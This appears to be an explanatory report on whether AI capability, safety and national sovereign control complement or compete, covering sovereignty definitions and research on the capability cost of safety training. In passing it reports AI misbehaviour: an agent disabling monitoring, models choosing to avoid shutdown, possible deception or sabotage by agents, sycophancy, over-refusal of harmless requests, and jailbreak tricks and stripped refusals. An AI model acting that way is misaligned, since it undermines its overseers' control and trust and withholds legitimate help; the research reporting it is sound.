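# Capability, Safety and Sovereign Control in AI Development: Complementary or in Tension?

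## What the three goals are and what it means for them to compete

Governments and AI companies want AI systems that can do a great deal (capability) and do not cause serious harm (safety), and they want to decide for themselves how to build, use or withhold those systems (sovereign control). Some people hold that these goals support one another, because a safe system earns trust and so finds more users, and a country with strong AI of its own can set its own rules. Others hold that work on safety takes effort away from capability, and that a country which insists on building everything at home will end up with worse AI.

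Whether the three goals compete already matters for public spending. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, tracks government-backed projects meant to make countries more self-reliant in AI. Its index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026).

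### Capability and safety

Capability is what an AI system can do, measured by tests or by work completed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also includes in its glossary definition how competently a system performs a task and under which conditions. The conditions matter because performance is uneven. When the review appeared in February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when newer ones surpass it. Training and running frontier models takes large amounts of computing power, or "compute".

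Safety is the degree to which an AI system avoids serious harm. Such harm can come from misuse, as when a fraudster has a model write scam letters; from error, as when a model gives a nurse the wrong dose; or from a system acting against its operators' intent, as when a software agent disables monitoring it was told to leave running.

Safety is easy to confuse with security and alignment. Security, in the same glossary, is resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's code. Alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions or values. The glossary doesn't specify whose, so a model that carries out a criminal's wishes is aligned with its user even though it is unsafe for everyone else.

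### Two senses of sovereign control

Sovereign control is a state's power to decide how companies and agencies build AI, who uses it and when to withhold it. The term covers two quite different problems. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* illustrates them by comparing Washington and New Delhi in February 2026.

The United States is a producer state, meaning that it hosts frontier developers. In practice, China is the only other one. The United States' problem is with its own companies. That month the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Froman asked whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can restrict its use of a decisive military technology, and whether the people remain sovereign if their government can use such technology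 without restriction.

India is a dependent state, meaning that it relies on frontier models made elsewhere. So are France, Canada and South Korea, though their wealth, talent or place in the supply chain gives them some influence, and writers on the subject usually call them middle powers. These governments worry about supply. By Froman's figures, the United States hosts roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

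Control in the first sense can reduce control in the second. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for every customer. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* pointed out that four months earlier a White House official had been inviting other governments to buy American systems and hold them "under your control". Washington showed that it could govern its developer, but customers abroad learned that what they had bought depended on a decision they had no part in.

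### How much control, and over what

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2025) defines AI sovereignty as domestic control over the data, compute, talent and energy that AI requires. He calls it strong if all of these inputs are domestic and weak if trusted allies hold some of them. Most countries have so far accepted weak sovereignty, for instance by running their AI on chips from the American company Nvidia. Frazier thinks a general move to strong sovereignty would be dangerous, for reasons covered in a later section.

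Strong sovereignty is out of reach for almost every country. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found control of every layer structurally infeasible because a few suppliers dominate at many points, from minerals to finished models. After a workshop in June 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called sovereignty "politically potent but analytically ambiguous" in Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. They suggested reading it as "AI agency", a country's ability to carry out choices in line with its national interests. A country with agency might rent a foreign model under a firm agreement and keep a weaker domestic one in reserve.

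That reading is more realistic, but it has a weakness. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) contrasts a "harder" sovereignty of self-sufficiency with a "softer" one of strategic autonomy, and warns that the softer kind may bring a false sense of security because the foreign vendor keeps its leverage. In *AI and sovereignty* (2026), the economist Allas gives a defence example. Britain owns its F-35 fighter jets and they have no literal off switch, but Washington could in theory withhold software updates and spare parts, which would degrade the fleet over time. Allas argues that substitutes nearly always exist, at some loss of quality, money or time. It is therefore more useful to ask where in the supply chain, and for which uses, more control justifies that loss than to ask whether a country has control. How well this applies to AI depends on how far the substitute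 lags behind. A second-best model may be good enough to translate tax forms but fail to defend a power grid against an attacker who has the best one.

The supply chain of AI is usually drawn as a stack of layers, and a state can hold one layer while lacking the next. Accounts differ on the number. Tanner and colleagues also count minerals, energy, networks and talent. Six layers are enough to follow most of the debate:

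| Layer | What a state with control can do | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Design or make the processors, or deny them to others | Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips |
| Data centres | Decide who gets computing power, and keep it running in a crisis | 32 countries host data centres built for AI |
| Data | Set terms for collecting, storing and training on it | Some countries require companies to store locally gathered data at home |
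| Models | Train a model, or adapt one to local language and law | Singapore has its own family of models for Southeast Asian languages |
| Deployment | Choose who runs a system and for what, and keep it in service | Amazon offers Europe a cloud with a European board and staff |
| Rules | Set standards and enforce them | The EU has its AI Act; China makes companies register algorithms |

The figures on chips and data centres come from *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute. The cases of Singapore and of national rules come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET calls the usual result "partial sovereignty". India, for example, builds its own language models and public computing facilities but relies on American chips and cloud companies.

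Even within a single layer, sovereignty can mean several things. Stanford HAI notes that "compute sovereignty" may refer to where a data centre is located, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the nationality of the company that supplied its chips. A data centre outside Paris that belongs to an American firm and runs on Nvidia processors is French by the first test and American by the other two. Vendors have taken advantage of this ambiguity. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026), a survey of products sold as "sovereign AI", found that those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of the customer's dependence on these companies without ending it.

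### What "controllable" can mean

The word "control" is also used in AI safety, where it refers to control over the AI system itself. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it as the ability to influence how a system behaves, including the ability to halt it. Someone who calls an AI system controllable may therefore mean that it obeys its operators, that the state can govern it by inspecting it or giving orders to its maker, or that it is free of foreign parts, which an outside supplier could tamper with or take away.

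Chinese policy is the best example of the word changing meaning, because it has used all three senses. In 2021 the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, a state body, issued ethical norms under which "controllability" required that people could shut down an AI system at any time. A technical guideline of May 2026 keeps this sense by asking for human supervision, intervention and correction at key stages, according to *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026).

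An earlier Chinese security law required "secure and controllable" technology in crucial sectors. Foreign companies read that as a demand for obedience to the state. Benton Institute's *Jitters in Tech World Over New Chinese Security Law* reports that they feared having to build in back doors or hand over encryption keys and source code. The third sense appears in a document by an engineer at the Ministry of Public Security, quoted in an interview in The Cipher Brief's *China’s Intentions*. The engineer explained that the real trend was a shift to domestic production, but officials could not write that, so they called it "independent and controllable".

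Two of the senses can appear in one speech. In April 2025 Xi Jinping spoke about AI to the Politburo, the leadership body of the Chinese Communist Party. According to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software in a passage about mastering high-end chips. In a later passage, about early warning and emergency response, he called for the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI. The summary defines neither term, but the first most naturally concerns foreign suppliers and the second dangerous behaviour.

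AI is not necessarily safer because it is built on domestic chips. The argument that it is safer uses "controllable" in two senses. Safe AI must be controllable in the sense that it obeys instructions, while AI built on domestic chips is controllable in the sense that it has no foreign parts. A model trained at home on domestic chips can still ignore its instructions, and an imported one can stop when told to. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* warned that Chinese officials might make a similar mistake by judging local firms more secure simply because they were local. The American version of the argument confuses human control of AI with government control of the companies that make it. A government can have power over a company whose engineers cannot stop a misbehaving model.

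The senses sometimes connect; for example, an operator needs access to the machines a system runs on to shut it down. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, meaning formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system, decide and act. A government that owned a data centre but left foreign contractors to run it would have much legal sovereignty but little operational sovereignty, which could become a safety problem in an emergency. Whether it would depends on the particular arrangement, so anyone who argues from sovereignty to safety has to supply those details.

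### Complements and trade-offs

Economists call two goods complements when more of one raises the value of the other, as with printers and ink. Two goods trade off when you can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. Capability and safety can be complements and also trade off, though people often assume that only one of these can be true.

Suppose a programme divides 100 units of effort between capability, C, and safety, S, and the value of the result is C × S.

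| Capability (C) | Safety (S) | Value (C × S) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 |

The two inputs always compete, because every unit given to one is taken from the other, but they are also always complements. An extra unit of capability adds 10 to the value when S is 10, and 50 when S is 50. The effect of moving effort from capability to safety depends on the starting split. Going from 90/10 to 80/20 raises the value by 700, while the same shift from 50/50 to 40/60 lowers it by 100. With these numbers, moving a little effort towards safety raises the value as long as C is well above S.

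Two people can disagree about whether more safety work would make the product better or worse and both be right, if they have different starting points in mind. They can also disagree because they measure different things. Someone who records only capability sees a loss of ten units in both moves, including the one that nearly doubled the value. Such a loss of capability, speed or money is called the "safety tax", and the loss alone does not show whether the added safety was worth it.

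The example only illustrates the logic. Nobody has a unit of safety, and multiplying capability by safety is an assumption. If value were C + S instead, every split would total 100 and none would be better than another. The fixed budget is also an assumption. With 120 units, the programme could put 60 into capability and 60 into safety, more of both than before, and some work may improve both at once. Anyone who claims there is a trade-off is therefore also claiming that something, whether money, time or skilled people, is in fixed supply.

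Real claims about AI have the same structure. Bengio and colleagues write that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, which makes safety a complement to capability in use. On sovereignty, Song and colleagues describe a trilemma in which no state can maximise control, access to frontier capability and coherence all at once. By coherence they mean that a state's regulation, industrial policy, budget and diplomacy fit together. In his foreword to the same paper, Tony Blair calls failure to use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. These claims can both be true, because a country with hardly any access to frontier models may gain real power over its affairs by importing some, while a country that already imports everything may have to accept weaker systems if it wants more control.

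### Questions to ask of any claim

Before looking for evidence that sovereign AI makes a country stronger and safer, one has to ask whose capability the claim refers to. A national laboratory may train a respectable model that few hospitals or firms adopt, while a country with no laboratory may use foreign models widely. Song and colleagues expect many countries to benefit more from the second approach.

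Safety also depends on who is being protected. The Stanford and Carnegie researchers found that debates about sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies seldom focus on cyberattacks, biological threats or rogue AI agents. Dependence on foreigners and the loss of informal jobs feel more immediate there. A policy that protects a country from being cut off by its supplier can still leave its neighbours unprotected if the resulting model helps someone make a weapon.

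Froman asks who has control. "The state" is not a specific enough answer, because a defence ministry, a court and a regulator are all parts of the state and may want opposite things from the same company. For a dependent state, control may also lie with an ally whose government changes every few years.

Finally, whether the goals compete can depend on the period considered. Allas compares sovereignty to insurance, which looks like waste in every year without a disaster, but she adds that a domestic industry can yield skills and bargaining power even if the disaster never comes. Bargaining power can also shrink over time. A country with scarce minerals or cheap electricity can threaten to withhold them, but the Stanford and Carnegie researchers suspect that this threat may work only once, because the AI companies will then look for other suppliers.

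## What safety measures cost in capability

Researchers measure the safety tax by giving a model the same tests twice, once before they train it to be safer and once afterwards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as a subtraction:

tax = Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θ₁)

Here θ₀ is the model's parameters before safety training, θ₁ is its parameters afterwards, and Φ is the score on a set of general tests. Parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. If a model scores 60 before safety training and 55 after, the tax is 5 points. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same subtraction to reasoning tests alone, and counts the tax as zero if the score does not fall.

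### Costs outside the formula

Under this formula, the tax is zero when a company finishes a model in March and tests it until June, because the model's score is the same in both months. The tax is also zero if the company never releases the model, even though the public then can't use it. The formula also leaves out the extra money spent on safety training.

General tests also miss refused requests, because their maths problems, science questions and the like rarely trigger what a model has learned about safety. A model could score as well as ever on them and still refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) therefore used questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. They copied four open-weight models of 27 to 72 billion parameters, disabled refusals in the copies, and had another AI model judge whether each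 original or its copy gave the more helpful answer. They measured the loss of helpfulness by how often the copy won.

Safety training usually reduced capability more in the five other languages tested, which included Chinese, Arabic and Thai, than in English. One model, Qwen3, appeared to lose little capability in some of these languages, but only because its safety training hardly took effect there. Outright refusals explained little of the loss on two of the three question sets. Both versions answered, but the safety-trained one tended to give fewer usable steps and cover less of the topic. Countries that import models built mainly around English may therefore lose more capability to safety training than the published scores suggest.

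### The tax on reasoning models

Researchers have written about an "alignment tax" since 2021. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed how large it could be in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One set of answers consisted of curt refusals after a short, fixed passage of reasoning. The other, from the SafeChain dataset, contained long chains of reasoning.

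| Version of the model | Average reasoning score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on curt refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The curt refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, its correct answers fell from 12 to 4. SafeChain weakened its reasoning far less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

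Safety training can also reduce a model's capability without making it safer. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on another reasoning model, LIMO32B. Training on SafeChain lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

The first two rows of the table show that teaching the model to reason had itself made it more dangerous. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) may partly explain why. It examined two smaller models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared the direction of the internal change that separates correct from incorrect reasoning with the direction of the change that separates refusing from complying. In most layers the angle between them was about 97 degrees, so they slightly opposed each other. At 90 degrees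 they would not interfere. This conflict between reasoning and safety is real, but it seems too slight to account for a loss of 31 points. The way Huang and colleagues trained the model probably accounts for much of the rest.

### Why safety training damages other skills

The usual safety method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples. At each step, the training program compares the model's output with an example answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. The parameters that affect safety also affect other abilities, so an adjustment that makes a model better at refusing to write a scam letter can make it worse at solving equations.

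Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the quickest way to make it safer is to raise the first by 3 and the second by 4. Raising the first would harm the model's arithmetic, while raising the second would have no effect on it. An engineer can protect the arithmetic by raising only the second parameter, but the safety gain is then smaller. If each parameter's contribution to the gain is its change multiplied by its influence on safety, and the influences are also 3 and 4, the gain falls from 25 (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) to 16 (4 × 4).

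Sun and colleagues do much the same with billions of parameters, using a method they call orthogonal gradient projection. They use a few hundred sample problems to estimate which combinations of parameter adjustments would affect general skills. They subtract those combinations from every safety training step and redo the estimate as training continues.

On Llama3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, ordinary safety training, first on safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, cut the average score over six general tests from 49.3 to 43.1. With projection, the average was 47.9. Ordinary training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, by only two points, but it cut the score for following instructions from 67.3 to 43.3. With projection, the instruction-following score was 57.7.

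As in the example with two parameters, the protection reduced safety somewhat. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the model scored 99.9 after ordinary training and 94.5 with projection, both far above the original 56.6. The method also protects only the skills that the engineer thinks to include. In a trial on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, sample problems about helpfulness did little to preserve accuracy on short factual questions, while problems about truthfulness preserved most of it. Projection also lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

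The paper also gives an overall "gain" of 33 per cent for the Llama model with projection, compared with 20 per cent without it. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests of safety and general ability, so a rise from 1.9 to 3.3 on the factual questions outweighs a loss of almost ten points on following instructions. Sun and colleagues advise reading it together with the individual scores.

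### Answers in another model's words

The source of the example answers also matters. Reasoning models differ in how long they work on a problem, how they phrase the steps and when they check them. Fine-tuning a model on safe answers from another model or from people shifts it towards an unfamiliar way of reasoning, which it may then use for mathematics too.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the model that Huang and colleagues had used. Before training the model, they asked it to restate the example reasoning and answers in its own words. When a restatement rambled without end or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text.

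Training on the original curt refusals reduced the model's average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5, while training on the restated versions reduced it only to 48.7. The average safety score was 99.5 with the original refusals and 96.3 with the restated ones. The further the training examples shifted the model from its original way of answering, the more reasoning ability it lost. Unfamiliar wording can't be the whole cause, though, because restating the answers in STAR-1, a more carefully written dataset, recovered only 3.4 points and still left the model almost 14 points below its original score.

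Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. This suggests that the model could already recognise many of these requests, and that much of the usual training is not needed to teach refusal.

### Where in an answer the damage arises

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trace part of the remaining damage to where in an answer training acts. They compared a model with a copy given a safety instruction. The two differed most over the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer, and much less after the thirtieth. If an answer to a harmful request opens with "Sure", the rest will probably comply.

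Fine-tuning on fixed answers gives every token the same weight, so in a 500-token reply, 98 per cent of the training signal comes from text after the first ten tokens. Training the model to reproduce that text can disturb how it reasons, even if the model wrote the example answers itself.

In on-policy self-distillation, their alternative, the model in training writes an answer to each question. A frozen copy, which has a safety instruction that the first model doesn't see, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token at each point in that answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Almost nothing changes where the two already agree, so most of the adjustment falls on the tokens that decide between refusing and complying. For harmless questions, the copy is told to be helpful instead, to discourage needless refusals.

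Fu and colleagues tested this on five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Safety training lowered scores on reasoning and coding tests by an average of 3.5 points when it used fixed answers that each model had written itself, and by 0.4 points when it used the new method. Two of the models scored higher than before safety training.

The largest Qwen3 model's average rose by 2.5 points because it did much better on two coding tests, but its GPQA science score fell from 58.8 to 56.6. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had no tax by the formula, but it refused 21 per cent of the harmless requests in one test set, up from none. Its reasoning scores don't reflect this drawback of the added safety.

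### Safety lessons during the original training

The methods so far all correct a model after it has been trained. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added invented news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision and behave well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total.

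The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. On scenarios with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers. Most of the difference remained after the usual fine-tuning.

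Tice and colleagues describe the effect on general capability as marginal. The average score over seven tests was 49 per cent for the ordinary model, 45 per cent with the documents added throughout training, and 47 per cent with them added only near the end. "Marginal" seems fair for the late additions but generous for the version trained with the documents throughout. That version's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing would earn 50 per cent, dropped from 66 to 55. Some of this may be chance. Each full run took roughly 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the team could not repeat runs to see how much the scores vary by themselves.

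### Losing a skill on purpose

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately lowered one of the scores of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model had been getting steadily better at breaking into software during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security-related text in its general training material and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

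Moonshot then ran a hacking test on the released model and on a version trained with the security material left in. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real programs, such as the Linux kernel, to run arbitrary code on the target. The version with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released one 81 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from general programming ability.

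Moonshot could instead have trained the model to refuse hacking requests, but refusals are a weak defence in an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads it can disable them, as Yoon and colleagues did for their experiment, whereas a skill that the model never fully acquired is harder to restore. K3's safeguards had also failed to prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to government tests reported by TechInformed.

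The formula gives Moonshot a tax of 9.5 points on this test, but whether that drop is harmful depends on the value of the skill tested. A model that gets worse at algebra is less useful to its users and nobody gains, but almost everyone is better off if it gets worse at designing nerve agents. A general score that counted both skills positively would fall in either case, so the tests in Φ should contain only skills that people want the model to have.

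Hacking is a dual-use skill, valuable to both attackers and defenders. A hospital checking its old software for holes needs much the same ability as a thief trying to break in. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot argued that open models help more organisations secure neglected software, but also said it did not want its release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China's draft export rules, published a week earlier, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities.

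A company that runs its model on its own servers can avoid part of this problem by offering the skill only to customers it has checked. Moonshot gave up that option when it decided to publish the weights, so the removal weakens the model for defenders and attackers alike. It may not hinder attackers much, because they can download a rival open model from DeepSeek that, by Moonshot's own count, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, 4.7 points higher than Moonshot's model.

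The removal could also have damaged ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the new model scored 61.2 per cent on the company's test of long coding projects, up from 55.95 for K3. Any damage was therefore smaller than the improvement from other sources, but there could still have been some, because K3.1 Pro also had much more training than K3. Measuring it would require the coding score of the version that kept the security material.

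### How large the tax is now

For each set of experiments, the table gives the higher and lower tax of the two methods, in points on a scale of 100. The tests differ from row to row, so comparisons between rows mean little.

| Experiments | Costlier method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 30.9 (curt refusals) | 7.1 (long reasoning) |
| Xie and colleagues, 7 billion | 39.3 (original refusals) | 9.1 (restated refusals) |
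| Sun and colleagues, Llama, 8 billion | 6.3 (ordinary training) | 1.4 (projection) |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen, 7 billion | 5.1 (ordinary training) | 1.9 (projection) |
| Fu and colleagues, average of five models | 3.5 (fixed answers) | 0.4 (self-distillation) |
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion | 4 (documents throughout) | 2 (documents added late) |

In every row, the method that sacrificed less capability cut the loss by at least half. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, part of that reduction came from accepting a smaller safety gain, but elsewhere the models stayed about as safe or lost a modest part of the gain. With the best current methods, a small open model loses perhaps zero to two points on average, although its score on a single skill can fall by ten. Even a loss of that size may matter to a company with a close rival.

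Differences of a point or two are also hard to tell from chance. Huang and colleagues found that SafeChain lowered one reasoning model's GPQA score by only 1.01 points, which is two of the test's 198 questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI tests, in which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 common tests, 29 of which no longer distinguish well between the leading models. If a safety measure leaves a model's score on such a test unchanged, that may only mean the test is too easy to show the damage.

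It is uncertain how far these findings apply to frontier models, which are much larger. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as the largest models that Fu and colleagues trained. Their results give some reason to expect smaller losses in larger models. With fixed answers, the loss fell from 7.4 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.7 for the largest. But the model that lost 31 points to curt refusals was four times the size of that largest Qwen3 model, so greater size does not prevent large losses from a crude method.

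Frontier developers also train differently from most of these experiments, which add safety in a separate stage at the end. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, for example, describes a late stage that trains for harmlessness and reasoning together, which could make the capability loss smaller than in the experiments. However, Sun and colleagues could have underestimated the loss, because they started with models that had already had some safety training. They measured only the loss from adding more, and the loss from the original safety training is unknown.

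The kind of safety matters most. Nearly all of these experiments train a model to refuse a harmful request in a single exchange, and even that protection is weak. After on-policy self-distillation, the largest Qwen3 model still produced 62 per cent of 159 harmful behaviours when testers tried a collection of known tricks on each. Frontier models now work for hours as agents, and they might deceive their operators or sabotage a task. Tice and colleagues point out that models of 6.9 billion parameters aren't capable enough for realistic studies of such behaviour. Measures against it, such as monitoring an agent or restricting its access to other systems, take time and make agents less convenient to use, and before-and-after test scores can't measure those effects.

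Measuring the capability loss that shows up in test scores requires the version of a frontier model from before its safety training, which only its developer has. Moonshot's comparison covered a single skill, but Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison. Publishing general test scores for both versions would show how much measurable capability frontier models lose in safety training.

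## When work on safety also makes AI more useful

Those who expect safety and capability to rise together, including Chinese officials who compare safety to a car's brakes, make three claims: some methods improve both at once, people hand more work to systems they can rely on, and accidents bring costs and restrictions that slow development. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. For example, comparing a model's scores before and after safety training can reveal a safety tax, but not whether people find more uses for the safer model.

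### Training from human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. A badly written formula is a safety problem because a system can score highly on it while doing something its designers never wanted. The researchers showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to the goal. A program learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised whatever the program rated highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip.

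The same method later made language models follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so a request to explain something might produce a list of similar requests. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3 on answers written by people and on people's rankings of the model's own answers. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

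How much credit safety research deserves for this success is debatable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out the argument that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please them also makes it smarter. Better code, for example, earns a higher rating even if it makes nobody safer.

They also found that chat models, which developers have trained to converse and follow instructions, were less well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The chat models' calibration error was on average 11.5 per cent higher than that of models without such training, so their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Human feedback made models easier to direct and far more useful, but it did not improve every property that matters for safety.

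### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

If safety and capability usually rose together, more capable models would do better on safety tests. Ren and colleagues checked this on 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on twelve general tests into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models' results as possible. The score accounted for about 71 per cent of that variation.

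They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings matched. When there are no ties, the formula for this rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models come first, second, third and fourth in capability, and first, second, fourth and third in safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. Identical rankings give 100 per cent and opposite rankings give −100 per cent.

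The table gives some of the results. A higher score on each test means safer behaviour. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
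| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Acting ethically in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 |

The more capable models knew more about ethics but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Training from human feedback can't fully explain this, because the correlation was almost the same, at −65.6 per cent, in models without chat training.

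Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting its score on part of a bias test as a safety result, when scores on that part have a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. Someone who just wants a more truthful assistant may not care where the improvement came from. But a high correlation is not evidence that safety work makes models more capable, because larger models could score higher on these tests even if nobody had worked on safety.

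### Whether reasoning makes models safer

Ren and colleagues did their work before reasoning models became common. In January 2026, Li, Zhen and colleagues at the Chinese company Huawei published *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a larger study of newer models. They tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used about 22,000 prompts, many of them disguised with one of 56 known tricks, and four further kinds of attack, which took 4.6 million requests in all. Another AI model judged each reply nine times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They classed a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful content.

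The three safest models were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next family. Li and colleagues think that reasoning gives a model a chance to correct itself after a harmful start. If so, the same self-correction that helps a model check a proof also helps it resist misuse.

However, the advantage depended on the attack. Ten of the models could answer with or without reasoning, and Li and colleagues give detailed results for four of them on one set of prompts, without the four further attacks. On average, 16.3 per cent of these four models' replies were unsafe with reasoning and 9.3 per cent without. Most of that gap came from the reasoning text, since only 10.8 per cent of the final answers after reasoning were unsafe. Under the most effective attack, reasoning instead lowered the average rate of unsafe replies across all the models by 5.8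 percentage points.

How a model learned to reason also mattered. Developers often use distillation, training one model on the output of a stronger one. Li and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. Under one kind of attack, the share of unsafe replies was 7.9 per cent for the original and 58.6 per cent for the distilled version. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar rise after a model learned to reason. Li and colleagues conclude that developers need to make safety an explicit goal alongside capability in these later stages of training too.

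In most model families, the larger models were easier to attack. Newer models from Alibaba and the French company Mistral were both safer and more capable than their predecessors, which Li and colleagues think may reflect more work on safety. But three models released in 2025, including Huawei's own openPangu, did worse than a small Llama model from 2024.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation that monitors models from 15 leading developers, found less safety benefit from reasoning. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that reasoning models were far more capable than others but only about equally safe, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. The two findings can both be true, because reasoning models can take the top three places in a ranking even if the average reasoning model is no safer than other models. Reasoning seems to help developers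 make models safer, though some have used it much better than others.

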